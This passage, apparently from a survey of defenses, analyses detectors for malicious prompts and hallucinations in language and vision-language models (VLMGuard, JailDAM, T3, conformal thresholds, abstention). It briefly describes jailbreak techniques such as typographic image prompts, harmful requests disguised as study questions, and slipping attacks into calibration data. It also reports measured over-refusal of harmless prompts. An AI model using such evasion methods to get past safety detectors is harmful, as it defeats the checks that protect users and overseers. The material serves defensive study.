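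They then trained classifiers on harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful questions from BeaverTails, and tested them on other datasets. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier detected only 29.0% of the harmful prompts in HarmBench and 41.7% of those in AdvBench. Classifiers trained with a different set of harmful questions did even worse, and one using a larger model detected none of the HarmBench prompts.

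Three further experiments suggest why. On familiar datasets, a naive Bayes classifier, which only counts words and short phrases, did nearly as well as the classifier with access to the model's representations. Most of the naive Bayes accuracies were above 95%. High accuracy on these datasets therefore doesn't show that a classifier has learned anything deeper than word and phrase counts.

Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each prompt with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so that a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The classifiers still flagged most of the altered prompts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier labeled only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench prompts benign. When GPT-4o then reworded these prompts without changing their meaning, the classifier labeled 96.0% benign, so it must have been reacting to the phrasing.

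Individual alarming words also caused errors. The classifiers wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions containing such words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

These are serious failures, but the drop on new datasets may be less severe than it looks, because Wang and colleagues report accuracy at a fixed cutoff. Scores can shift up or down on a new dataset while the ranking stays useful. The Llama classifier that caught 29.0% of HarmBench wrongly flagged 14.0% of harmless prompts from Dolly, another unfamiliar dataset. Those two rates give one point on the ROC curve, and the area under a curve through that point (the AUROC) could be anywhere from 0.86 × 0.29, or 25%, to 1 − 0.14 × 0.71, or 90%. The rates therefore show that the cutoff does not carry over to new datasets, but they are not enough to determine whether the ranking does.

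In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026) measured how well a linear classifier ranks harmful prompts above harmless ones. They trained it on 12 of 13 text benchmarks and tested it on the remaining one, leaving out each benchmark in turn. With Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC on HarmBench was about 81%. Wang's classifier caught 29% of the harmful prompts with the same model and benchmark. The two setups differ in the layer and type of classifier, but a fair part of the improvement probably comes from training on a dozen datasets, which makes it harder to succeed by learning the style of just one.

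They also improved the representations with little extra computation by adding an instruction to classify the input as malicious or benign, then reading the last token. On HarmBench, this raised the AUROC from 81% to 91%, although the average gain was at most about 4 points. With Llama and Gemma, the meaningless labels A and B worked about as well as the real ones, so the instruction seems to help by prompting the model to classify the input at all, rather than by specifying what to look for. VLMGuard also reads the prompt's last token, so the same instruction might help it.

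David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which malicious-prompt classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of AUROC on unfamiliar datasets. VLMGuard lost only 3 points in the transfer test, but this is a single result on an easy target, which is not enough to conclude that it generalizes better. For harder prompts, it seems safer to expect a loss closer to Fomin's range, which would still leave a useful detector.

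The back-translation test suggests that VLMGuard's classifier is somewhat protected against learning how prompts are phrased. But nobody has run Wang's two simplest tests on it, which are counting words and swapping the harmful content for something innocent. In a vision-language model, researchers could also run the second test by keeping the words and replacing a dangerous picture with a safe one.

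Wang and colleagues also report that the language models themselves identified harmful prompts almost perfectly when asked. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, classified 99.5% of HarmBench correctly. The judges in Fang's experiments did far worse because many of the prompts they judged are requests for advice or depend on a picture. For openly harmful text, asking the model may be the better method.

### Learning only from harmless prompts

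The attacks that VLMGuard learns from may soon be out of date. Some detectors avoid this dependence by learning only what harmless prompts look like. Nian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *JailDAM*, built such a detector for vision-language models. It also uses a written description of what is forbidden, and works as follows:

1. GPT-4o turns a content policy into short concepts, 40 for each category of harm. For privacy violations, these include tracking pixels, data breaches and biometric leaks. The vectors for these concepts form a memory.
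2. CLIP, a model that represents text and images as comparable vectors, encodes the prompt's words and its picture separately.
3. JailDAM compares each of the two vectors with every concept in the memory and converts the similarities to shares that add up to 1, using softmax. The two lists of shares together describe the prompt.
4. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it, trains on these lists for safe prompts only.
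5. For a new prompt, the score is the reconstruction error, meaning the average squared difference between the list and the autoencoder's copy of it. The detector flags the prompt if the error is above a threshold.

Suppose the memory held only three concepts (weapons, tracking people and fraud) and prompts contained only text. Safe prompts are about equally unrelated to all three, so the autoencoder learns to output roughly a third for each. A prompt with shares of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 has a reconstruction error of about 0.002. A request for help secretly following someone might have shares of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. If the autoencoder still outputs a third for each, the error is about 0.11, or about 50 times as large.

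A question about how to stop an app from tracking you could produce the same three shares and therefore get the same score, because the list records which forbidden topics a prompt is close to, not what the user wants to do. JailDAM can learn to accept such questions only if its safe training prompts include enough of them.

The memory also changes during use. When a new prompt triggers an update, JailDAM finds the concepts most similar to it, adds up their vectors weighted by similarity, and subtracts the sum from the prompt's vector. The remainder represents the part of the prompt that the memory doesn't yet describe, and it replaces the least-used concept. Nian and colleagues give conflicting conditions for an update. In their overview diagram, an update happens when the prompt's similarity to the memory is low, but in their equation it happens when the largest share is above a cutoff.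 The choice matters because the first rule would collect unfamiliar material, while the second would collect variations on known harms.

JailDAM needs CLIP but not access to the internals of the model it protects, so it works with closed models. Nian and colleagues tested it on JailBreakV and two other attack collections, MM-SafetyBench and FigStep. The table compares its AUROC with that of the best competing detector. One competitor, GradSafe, compares a prompt's gradients with those of known unsafe prompts. The last two columns are from a separate experiment on the effect of updating.

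| Malicious prompts | Best rival | JailDAM | JailDAM, with updates | JailDAM, without updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 85.14% (GradSafe) | 94.72% | 94.72% | 90.44% |
| FigStep | 86.15% (HiddenDetect) | 96.08% | 94.49% | 83.79% |
| JailBreakV | 90.82% (GradSafe) | 94.65% | 87.34% | 85.26% |

The two columns for JailDAM with updates should match, but they match only on MM-SafetyBench. They differ by 7 points on JailBreakV, and if the lower figure is correct, GradSafe was the better detector there. The gains from updating range from 2 to 11 points and are more trustworthy, because each comes from comparing two runs within the same experiment.

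A larger problem is that all the benign test prompts came from one collection, MM-Vet, and none of the malicious ones did. A detector that only recognized MM-Vet prompts would get an excellent AUROC. Nian and colleagues did not include a control with benign and malicious prompts from the same source, or a test with unusual harmless prompts. These omissions matter more here than for VLMGuard because this kind of detector works by flagging unfamiliar prompts.

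The choice of benign prompts affects the measured AUROC. On JailBreakV, HiddenDetect scored 83% in Nian and colleagues' tests, which used MM-Vet as the benign prompts, and 90% in Fang and colleagues' tests, which used captioning prompts. Both groups tested it with LLaVA-1.6 models of about the same size.

Updating JailDAM's memory may also help less in practice, because the tests contained many attacks it could learn from. The share of malicious prompts in each test can be estimated from a rival detector that ranked prompts no better than chance, since such a detector's average precision roughly equals that share. The estimates are 76% for MM-SafetyBench, 59% for JailBreakV and 33% for FigStep. In ordinary traffic, where perhaps one prompt in 200 is malicious, most unfamiliar material would be harmless, and the memory might gradually fill up with it.

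In another test, the AUROC rose sharply as the number of concepts per category increased from 5 to 15, stayed about level up to 40, and then fell slightly.

### Treating unusual text as unsafe

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes T3, a detector that works without a list of harms. T3 handles only text, so its results are indirect evidence about vision-language models, but Ganguly and colleagues tested it on many more kinds of harmful content than Nian and colleagues used.

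T3 starts with about 40,000 safe instructions from three public datasets. Three embedding models, which turn text into vectors that reflect its meaning, encode each of them. Around each safe prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach its k nearest neighbors among the safe prompts. A new prompt then gets four measurements from each embedding model:

- Precision is 1 if the new prompt lies inside at least one of these balls and 0 otherwise.
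- Density reflects how many of the balls contain it.
- Recall uses a ball around the new prompt itself, large enough to reach its k nearest neighbors among the other new prompts. It is the share of the safe prompts that this ball contains.
- Coverage is 1 if that ball contains any safe prompt at all.

This gives twelve numbers per prompt. T3 models the numbers typical of safe prompts with either a mixture of Gaussians or a one-class support vector machine, which learns a boundary around the safe examples. T3 treats new prompts with improbable numbers as suspicious.

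Recall and coverage depend on which other prompts are in the same batch. With k = 5, the ball around each prompt extends to the five nearest other prompts in the batch. If a batch of 1,000 contains 100 similar attacks, the ball around each attack extends only to other attacks, so it may contain no safe prompts, and both measurements are then zero. If the batch contains a single attack, its ball extends to five ordinary prompts. It will then also contain about 5 in 1,000 of the safe reference prompts, which is the value that Ganguly and colleagues derive for a normal prompt. Precision and density could still expose the lone attack, but recall and coverage don't help T3 when attacks are rare, so a test set full of similar attacks is easier than real traffic.

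The table compares T3's two versions with DuoGuard, a safety classifier trained on harmful examples.

| Harmful text | T3, one-class machine | T3, Gaussian mixture | DuoGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 99.4% | 98.9% | 82.7% |
| AdvBench | 95.8% | 96.8% | 82.4% |
| JailbreakBench | 86.2% | 75.9% | 68.2% |
| HarmBench | 81.0% | 75.8% | 80.1% |
| BeaverTails | 60.8% | 72.8% | 85.3% |
| XSTest | 58.0% | 67.9% | 84.2% |

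T3's best results need the same caution as JailDAM's. OffensEval consists of offensive social media posts, whereas the safe examples are instructions to an assistant, so T3 could tell them apart by genre alone. DuoGuard far outperformed T3 on BeaverTails and XSTest, where harmful requests often look like ordinary questions. A detector of unusual text will miss a harmful request if its wording is typical.

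Ganguly and colleagues also report that T3, trained only on English, detects harmful text in at least 14 other languages about as well as in English. The safe examples in these tests came from the original, mostly English, collection, so the tests don't show whether T3 would let through a harmless question in Japanese or Arabic. If it flags everything in an unfamiliar language, its detection rate would be high, but many users would find the assistant useless. Adding harmless prompts in each language to the test sets would show whether it does this.

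There is better evidence on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, which OR-Bench collects to measure excessive refusals. With the threshold set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, T3 wrongly flagged 22% of the safe ones with the Gaussian mixture and 25% with the one-class machine. DuoGuard flagged 44%, and a small version of Llama Guard 3 flagged 15%. Learning from safe examples alone therefore led to fewer false alarms than some detectors trained on attacks produced, but not the fewest.

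T3 can detect attacks disguised as normal requests. It reached an AUROC of 98% on a set of jailbreaks that rewrite harmful requests as innocent-sounding study questions. But it failed when the safe examples contained objectionable material. Ganguly and colleagues labeled the answers people preferred "safe" and the ones they rejected "harmful". The preferred answers included lists of profanities, and every detector tested, including those trained on harmful examples, performed close to chance.

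A detector trained on attacks needs new examples when attackers change their methods. One trained only on harmless prompts avoids this, but it needs new examples whenever users start asking about new topics. T3 reached an AUROC of about 90% on many benchmarks with only 1,000 examples.

Someone still has to check that the examples in the safe collection are harmless. If an engineer updates the collection from a system's logs without checking them, a few attacks will get in, and the detector will learn to treat similar ones as normal. VLMGuard is designed to make use of such contamination. Neither JailDAM nor T3 has been tested in the way VLMGuard was when its classifier gave mostly low scores to unusual MMMU exam questions.

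## Setting the threshold and limiting false alarms

Most of the results so far are AUROCs, which summarize a detector's performance over all thresholds. A deployed detector uses one threshold, usually one that flags few normal examples, and the AUROC is a poor guide to performance at that threshold. False-positive rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of the ROC curve's width, so a detector that detects no hallucinations or malicious prompts at those rates can still have an AUROC of 99%.

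Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested lexical similarity and a variant of semantic entropy on SVAMP, a set of arithmetic word problems, with a small math model from the Qwen family. Both scores had AUROCs of about 85%. But with false alarms limited to 10%, the entropy score detected 54% of the prompts on which the model tended to hallucinate, and lexical similarity detected none. The researchers had reduced each answer to its final number, and two different numbers share no wording, so lexical similarity was probably at its lowest as soon as one of the 20 sampled answers differed from the rest. They suggest that this also happened on more than 10% of the normal prompts, so any threshold that caught a hallucination would have flagged more than 10% of them too.

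### VLMGuard at strict thresholds

Fang and colleagues report three operating points for VLMGuard, each consisting of the true-positive and false-positive rates at one threshold. They measured these rates on the mixture of VLGuard and MLLMGuard with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, where the AUROC was 94.37%. The table applies the rates to 100,000 prompts, 500 of them malicious.

| False-positive rate | True-positive rate | Malicious prompts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
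|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.84% | 95% | 475 | 10,786 | 4% |
| 1% | 74.50% | 373 | 995 | 27% |
| 0.1% | 33.27% | 166 | 100 | 63% |

Catching nearly all the attacks would produce more than 20 false alarms for each correct one. At the strictest setting, most alarms are correct, but two thirds of the attacks go undetected.

Alarms are much more reliable on the test set than in ordinary traffic because 51% of the test prompts are malicious. On the test set, the 1% setting produces about 437 correct alarms and six false ones, so almost 99% of alarms are correct. The area under the precision-recall curve also depends on the share of malicious prompts, so the 93.62% that Fang and colleagues report doesn't carry over to ordinary traffic.

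Balanced accuracy is also a bad target when attacks are rare, because it gives both classes equal weight. It is 92% at the loosest setting in the table and 87% at the 1% setting, so an engineer who maximized it would choose the loosest setting, which produces 10,786 false alarms.

The strictest setting, which allows a false alarm rate of 0.1%, is also uncertain because 0.1% of the 558 benign test prompts is only about half a prompt. The threshold presumably lies just above the highest benign score. A new benign prompt is as likely as any of the 558 to score highest, so it would have a 1 in 559 chance, or 0.18%, of crossing that threshold. At that rate there would be 178 false alarms instead of 100, and slightly less than half of all alarms would be correct. The 1% setting is based on about five false alarms, so sampling error alone means its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.4% to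 2%.

Estimating a 0.1% false alarm rate from ten false alarms would take 10,000 benign prompts. They are easy to collect from a log, but someone has to check them for attacks. At a contamination ratio of 0.005, an unchecked log of 10,000 prompts would contain about 50 attacks. If most of these scored higher than the benign prompts, a threshold that only ten prompts exceeded would be far too high, and the detector would miss most attacks.

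### Conformal p-values

The argument about the 559th prompt also gives a general way to set thresholds. Suppose we have the scores of 999 normal prompts, called the calibration set, and a new normal prompt arrives. If the 1,000 prompts are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the new score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, whatever the distribution of the scores. It has a 5% chance of being among the top 50, so flagging every prompt that ranks there causes false alarms on 5% of normal prompts.

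The conformal p-value expresses a prompt's rank as a fraction. For a prompt with score t and n calibration prompts, it is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ t) / (1 + n)

If 49 of 999 calibration prompts score at least as high as a new prompt, the new prompt's p-value is (49 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.05. Flagging prompts with a p-value of at most α limits the false-alarm rate to α on average. With n calibration prompts, the p-value cannot be lower than 1/(n + 1), so a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 calibration prompts.

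### Combining several scores

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli use conformal p-values to combine several uncertainty scores, so they can flag a prompt even if most of the scores miss it. Flagging a prompt whenever any p-value is below 0.1 would cause too many false alarms. With three independent scores, the false alarm rate would be 1 − 0.9³, or 27%.

They instead adapt the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard way of running many statistical tests at once, in a version that allows the tests to depend on one another. Magesh and Veeravalli had already used it with two coauthors to detect out-of-distribution images. The procedure sorts the K p-values from smallest to largest and compares the j-th with

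α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)] × j/K

The detector flags the prompt if any p-value is at or below its threshold. The constant ε is a safety margin in case the calibration set is unrepresentative.

For example, with three scores, a 10% false-alarm target and an ε of 0.1, a prompt might have these results against 999 calibration prompts:

| Score | Calibration prompts scoring at least as high | p-value | Threshold |
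|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 24 | 0.025 | 0.0165 |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 29 | 0.030 | 0.0331 |
| Lexical similarity | 199 | 0.200 | 0.0496 |

The procedure flags this prompt because 0.030 is below 0.0331. Neither of the two small p-values is below the lowest threshold, so neither would have been enough alone. If the spectral eigenvalue score's p-value had been 0.15, the procedure would not have flagged the prompt.

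We can show that this limits false alarms by giving each p-value a weight of 1 if it is at or below the lowest threshold, 1/2 if it is between the lowest and the middle one, 1/3 if it is between the middle and the highest one, and 0 otherwise. An alarm requires one p-value at or below the lowest threshold, two at or below the middle one or three at or below the highest one, so the weights add up to at least 1 whenever there is an alarm. On a normal prompt, a p-value has a probability of about 0.0165 of falling in each of the three intervals. Its average weight is therefore 0.0165 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3), or 0.030, and the total of the three weights averages 0.091. A total that is never negative and averages 0.091 can reach 1 at most 9.1% of the time. This is true however strongly the scores are correlated.

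The remaining 0.9 percentage points are the safety margin. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli want the limit to hold for the particular calibration set an engineer has collected, not just on average over all possible ones. Their theorem guarantees this with a chosen level of confidence if the calibration set is large enough. With four scores, a 10% target and an ε of 0.5, 5,000 calibration prompts are enough for 95% confidence, but 1,000 give no guarantee. With 1,000 prompts, the lowest threshold depends on only the eight highest calibration scores, which can easily be unrepresentative.

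The procedure can be much stricter than necessary. If the four scores always agreed, these settings would flag a normal prompt only 3.2% of the time. The detector would miss some hallucinations it could have caught within the 10% limit.

### How many hallucinations the combination detects

Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tested the method with four scores on two of the question collections from the HaloScope experiments. The scores were lexical similarity, two forms of semantic entropy, and the spectral eigenvalue score, which estimates how many distinct meanings the sampled answers have. The table shows the share of hallucination-prone prompts detected at a 10% false-alarm rate (the detection power), then the AUROC.

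| Model and questions | Combination, power | Spectral eigenvalue, power | Lexical similarity, power | Combination, AUROC | Spectral eigenvalue, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, CoQA | 71.0% | 68.1% | 66.2% | 91.4% | 89.2% |
| Mistral-7B, CoQA | 57.2% | 61.1% | 40.0% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoQA | 65.1% | 63.1% | 68.3% | 90.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-v2-Lite, CoQA | 68.3% | 65.4% | 72.8% | 91.3% | 88.8% |
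| Llama-2-13B, TriviaQA | 86.5% | 85.3% | 29.6% | 95.1% | 94.4% |
| Mistral-7B, TriviaQA | 81.7% | 84.8% | 45.0% | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 88.0% | 85.9% | 57.3% | 95.4% | 94.5% |
| DeepSeek-v2-Lite, TriviaQA | 90.9% | 89.5% | 45.2% | 96.6% | 95.9% |

Combining the scores protects against choosing a bad one. Lexical similarity was the best single score in two of the CoQA rows and the worst in every TriviaQA row. On SVAMP and GSM8K, where lexical similarity detected nothing, the combination still detected 86% to 93% in the main tests.

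The combination has a smaller advantage over a single score that is consistently good. The spectral eigenvalue score alone had an average power of 75.4% over the eight rows, against 76.1% for the combination. Its lowest result was better than the combination's, and it beat the combination by 3 to 6.5 points on both math collections. Engineers with labeled examples from their own system may do as well by testing each score and choosing the best.

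These experiments also don't test the false-alarm guarantee, because Li, Magesh and Veeravalli tuned the thresholds to give a 10% false-alarm rate instead of using the formula's thresholds. Most tests used 1,000 calibration prompts, which they acknowledge is too few for a strong guarantee. When they used 5,000, a number chosen to satisfy the theorem, detection power changed by less than 4 points. It is still unknown how much detection power would be lost by using the formula's thresholds.

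### What the limit leaves out

The guarantee covers only prompts that the labeling rule counts as normal. Building the calibration set requires reference answers, because the rule uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's answers with them. Long but correct answers can fail this comparison. If such answers also tend to look more uncertain, the detector will flag more than 10% of the prompts that the model answers correctly. On the FactCHD dataset, so few answers passed that Li, Magesh and Veeravalli had trouble gathering enough normal prompts.

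The false-alarm rate is also an average over all normal prompts, so it can be low even when the rate for a small group is much higher. If 2% of harmless prompts are in Portuguese and the detector flags 30% of those, these false alarms add only 0.6 percentage points to the overall rate. Fang and colleagues recommend monitoring false-positive rates separately for different languages and groups of users.

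Limiting false alarms doesn't limit the number of missed hallucinations. To limit misses, an engineer can calibrate on known hallucinations and place the threshold below, say, 95% of their scores. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) did this for systems that answer from retrieved documents, using scores that measure how closely an answer matches the documents in meaning. The detector caught about 95% of hallucinations on all four test collections, as intended. It raised no false alarms on artificial errors, which Sinha made by swapping answers between questions, but on the HaluEval collection, where ChatGPT wrote the false answers, it also flagged every correct answer.

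The guarantee held on HaluEval, but the detector was useless because a threshold low enough to catch 95% of false answers also flagged every correct one. The average scores were close, at 0.332 for false answers and 0.302 for correct ones, and calibration sets the threshold but cannot make the scores separate the two groups better. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, did better. It caught 67% of the false answers and wrongly flagged 7% of the correct ones, whereas Sinha estimates that the similarity scores would flag about 78% of correct answers at the same detection rate.

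### When the normal examples change

All of these guarantees assume that calibration examples and new ones are exchangeable, but a limit on false alarms requires this only of the normal examples. *ConformalGuard* (2026), a paper on filtering email with language models, points out that attackers who disguise their messages can lower the detection rate but cannot raise the false-alarm rate on legitimate mail. But they can threaten the guarantee by getting their own messages into the calibration set.

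This kind of limit also holds when the share of abnormal examples changes, which is an advantage over other ways of choosing a threshold. In *HalluScan* (2026), researchers chose thresholds on one subject for the best F1 score, which combines precision with the share of hallucinations caught, and then applied them to other subjects. Models hallucinated on 93% of scientific questions but only 2.5% of common-sense ones. Thresholds chosen on the scientific questions had an F1 of about 0.06 on the common-sense ones, barely above the 0.05 from flagging every answer.

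The limit on false alarms no longer holds if the normal examples change. Suppose the normal prompts used for calibration are half trivia questions and half math problems, and the threshold flags 2% of the trivia questions and 18% of the math problems. The overall false-alarm rate is 10%, as intended. If users later send only math problems, the rate rises to 18%, even though the detector hasn't changed.

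Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of change in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, using LLaMA-3-8B. They calibrated on an equal mixture of TriviaQA and GSM8K and tested on 100 mixtures with other proportions. Like Sinha, they calibrated on hallucinations to limit misses. With one fixed threshold, the share of hallucinations caught was close to the target on average but varied widely between mixtures.

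To address this, Wang, Bakman and colleagues compute a separate threshold for each new question. They keep only the calibration examples most similar to the question, give the closest ones the most weight, and set the threshold from the weighted scores, so the threshold for a math problem depends mostly on other math problems. This kept the detection rate closer to the target across the mixtures, and it should do the same for the false alarm rate if the calibration examples are normal ones. However, they prove their guarantees only for versions that use a trained classifier to estimate which collection a question comes from. The similarity version, which they used on hallucinations, has only experimental support.

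A related approach weights each calibration example by a density ratio, which is how much more common that kind of example is in the new data than in the old. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) estimates these ratios from prompt embeddings. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, its sets of candidate answers included the right answer more reliably than sets from standard calibration when the test questions covered a different subject from the calibration questions.

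Density ratios can also fail without warning. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, estimated them by training a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones. For three of four safety classifiers, the embeddings had so many dimensions that the simple classifier separated the two groups perfectly. It therefore treated every old prompt as unlike the new ones, and all the weights fell to the same minimum value, which is the same as not weighting the prompts. Reducing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised coverage, the rate that calibration is meant to guarantee, by 33 percentage points for one safety classifier and 20.5 for another. Leong tested this remedy only on changes over time.

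Engineers can also watch for changes and recalibrate when they find one. Leong's monitor compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference sample by measuring the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. If 10% of the reference scores are above 0.5 and 40% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 0.3. The monitor detected 86.8% of changes, after an average of about 40 prompts with the shorter window. The test was fairly easy because the reference prompts were benign and most of the new ones were harmful. On more varied traffic, the monitor's own false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent unless Leong recalibrated it on representative prompts.

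The monitor reacts to any change in the scores, including an increase in attacks that leaves the false-alarm rate on harmless prompts unchanged. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a more specific test that uses conformal p-values computed from hidden representations to check whether incoming prompts still come from any of the known sources. This test could show when old calibration data no longer apply, but someone would still have to collect and label new examples.

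Some changes that affect calibration do not appear in the prompts. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) studies systems in which several language models see one another's answers. The calibrated sets of candidate answers were supposed to contain the right one 90% of the time, but they did so only 74% of the time when all the other models gave the same wrong answer. The questions had not changed, so weighting calibration examples by their similarity to the question could not have corrected the error. The calibration data would have to come from models under the same pressure from other models' answers.

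## What a deployed system does with the detector's score

A threshold determines which examples a detector flags, but the consequences of a mistake depend on what the system does next. At the 1% false-positive setting described above, VLMGuard would flag about 373 malicious and 995 harmless prompts out of 100,000. If the system refuses them all, 995 harmless requests go unanswered. If it passes them to a more accurate classifier, most of those false alarms only add some computation. Engineers therefore have to choose the threshold and the action together.

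### Before the model answers

A deployed system can act on a prompt detector's score before the assistant generates anything. Refusing a flagged prompt is quick, but a false alarm turns away someone with a legitimate request. The system can instead ask the user to explain the request. An honest user then has to send one more message, and an attacker can lie. If the detector misses an attack, only the model's own safety training and any later checks can stop it.

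A person can judge doubtful prompts better but much more slowly. At two minutes each, the 1,368 alarms above would take about 46 hours to review. Few users would wait that long, so human review is more useful for account decisions, appeals and new training labels than for individual answers.

Fang and colleagues recommend treating VLMGuard's output as a soft signal, with human review and audit logs, instead of silently blocking prompts. They also describe VLMGuard as one of several layers of defense, because attackers can study a published detector.

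One test in the VLMGuard paper shows how hard it is to measure resistance to attackers. The researchers replaced the picture in each malicious prompt with an image of the prompt's text, in black letters on white, and added a generic request to follow the instructions in the image. VLMGuard's AUROC on the MSSBench mixture rose from 91.95% without this attack to 95.65% with it. Because the researchers altered only the malicious prompts, the detector may have been recognizing pictures of text. They could have tested this by rendering harmless instructions in the same way.

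VLMGuard requires hidden representations, and its overhead depends on which model supplies them. In the co-served mode, the assistant is an open VLM that already computes them, so only the small classifier adds computation. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on an A100, a data-center graphics processor, running the classifier took 0.25 milliseconds per prompt and 2.52 MB of memory. The memory figure looks too low for the network that Fang and colleagues describe, because its first layer alone would take about 7 MB at two bytes per weight, but either amount is negligible compared with the VLM's memory use.

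The pre-filter mode is for closed assistants such as GPT-5.4, whose representations outsiders cannot read. A separate open VLM processes the prompt first, and the system queries the assistant only if VLMGuard classifies the prompt as benign. Fang and colleagues write that the overhead in both modes is minor relative to a VLM's forward pass, but the pre-filter mode itself adds a VLM forward pass. It also needs memory for the open model's weights, about 14 GB for seven billion parameters at two bytes each, and the assistant cannot start until the check finishes.

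### Withholding an answer

Hallucination detectors usually act later than malicious-prompt detectors. Liu and colleagues average their scores over the whole answer, so the final score is available only once the answer is complete. A system that shows text as the model writes it would then have to retract a flagged answer or add a warning. The probes of Obeso and colleagues can mark a doubtful name or date as soon as it appears. Readers can still use an answer that carries a warning, so a false alarm does little harm, although they may start to ignore warnings that are often wrong.

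The system can also withhold the answer. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) calls this selective answering. The model generates an answer, and a separate confidence estimator withholds it if the estimated confidence is below a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong.

Withholding more answers doesn't always make the remaining ones more reliable. In the first section's table of six capital cities, half of the answers are wrong. Withholding answers with suspicion scores above 0.65 removes Jeddah and Toronto, which are both wrong, and gives a coverage of 67% and a risk of 25%. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 also removes Astana, which is correct, so coverage falls to 50% and risk rises to 33%.

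*KGHaluBench* (2026), a benchmark of questions built from a knowledge graph, shows how much abstention can affect a model's hallucination rate. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both answered 38.80% of the questions correctly. Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, so Llama must have declined about 31% of the questions and Gemma about 3%. The risk, or the share of answered questions with a hallucination, was 44% for Llama and 60% for Gemma. Both models declined without an external detector.

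Other models on the same benchmark declined to answer more often. GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half of the questions, and GPT-oss-20B declined 56%. *KGHaluBench* recommends that models at least explain how to find reliable information when they decline.

Training a model to abstain can work better than applying a threshold to a detector's score. In preliminary experiments, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* found that TruthRL, a reinforcement-learning method, had lower risk than selective answering at the same coverage when both started from the same model. The paper attributes this advantage to better answers rather than better decisions about when to abstain. However, a trained model has one fixed coverage, while a threshold can be set more strictly for a hospital than for a trivia game. The paper's own method, TAPS, therefore keeps the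 decision outside the model.

A simple instruction to abstain is another strong alternative. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) combines such an instruction with a separate abstention gate and tests the combination on 50 items. The instruction alone eliminated hallucinations in GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o. With the gate, GPT-3.5-turbo's hallucination rate fell from 6% to 4%, or from three items to two, but GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o needlessly declined 10% of the answerable items.

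The grading problem described earlier also affects these error rates. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an exact-match test can mark a valid answer wrong, so a system that withholds a correct answer may appear to have avoided an error.

Some questions have no correct answer. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) separates whether an answer is correct from whether the question can be answered. If someone asks what year Sydney became Australia's capital, generating another answer won't produce a correct year, so the system should point out the false premise.

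*SIRIN* (2026) is a toolkit for systems that answer from supplied text. It can check before generation whether the text contains an answer, and afterward whether the response is faithful to the text. In a test with Qwen3-4B on SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset that includes unanswerable questions, a trained probe reached an AUROC of 87.9%. The three best uncertainty scores, which need no labels, reached 58.8% to 67.4%. Combining uncertainty scores raised the best result by only 1.6 points.

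Withholding a long answer because of one doubtful date also withholds the useful parts. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that splits a draft into claims, scores the uncertainty of each and removes the least reliable ones. A false alarm therefore removes one true statement instead of the whole answer. Calibration determines how much detail remains.

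### Retrieving sources or trying again

A system can also search for evidence when a score is suspicious. Alansari and Luqman describe a method that uses Bayesian estimation to decide after each step whether to keep retrieving, balancing accuracy against the amount of retrieval. Suppose a claim has a 30% chance of being false, and a search is four times as likely to find a contradicting document if the claim is false as if it is true. Finding one changes the odds that the claim is false from 3:7 to 12:7, or a 63% chance. A second, independent document raises the chance to 87%, and the system might stop there.

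A false alarm that triggers retrieval adds only a search and some delay, so the threshold for retrieval can be lower than the threshold for refusal. However, the model may change a correct answer if the search returns an unreliable source.

Regenerating the answer is simpler, but it can replace a correct answer with a false one. Suppose a detector flags 60 answers, 40 false and 20 correct, and a second attempt is correct for 30% of the questions the model first got wrong and 80% of those it first got right. Regenerating would fix 12 answers and spoil four. If only 10 of the 60 were false, it would fix three and spoil 10. Misconceptions are especially hard to fix by regenerating because the model tends to repeat them.

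Passing the question to a stronger model may help with these, but if that model costs ten times as much and receives 20% of the questions, the average cost per question triples. The HaloScope experiments measured how well the score ranks answers, but didn't test whether any of these actions would improve the answers users get. The evidence on routing is much better for harmful requests, for which two companies have published detailed results.

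### Anthropic's cascade

Anthropic protects its Claude models with classifiers that it trains on synthetic examples generated from written rules about what is allowed. In its experiments, the rules concern chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic reports that the first version reduced the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computation by 23.7% and the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

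Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a cheaper successor, which works as follows:

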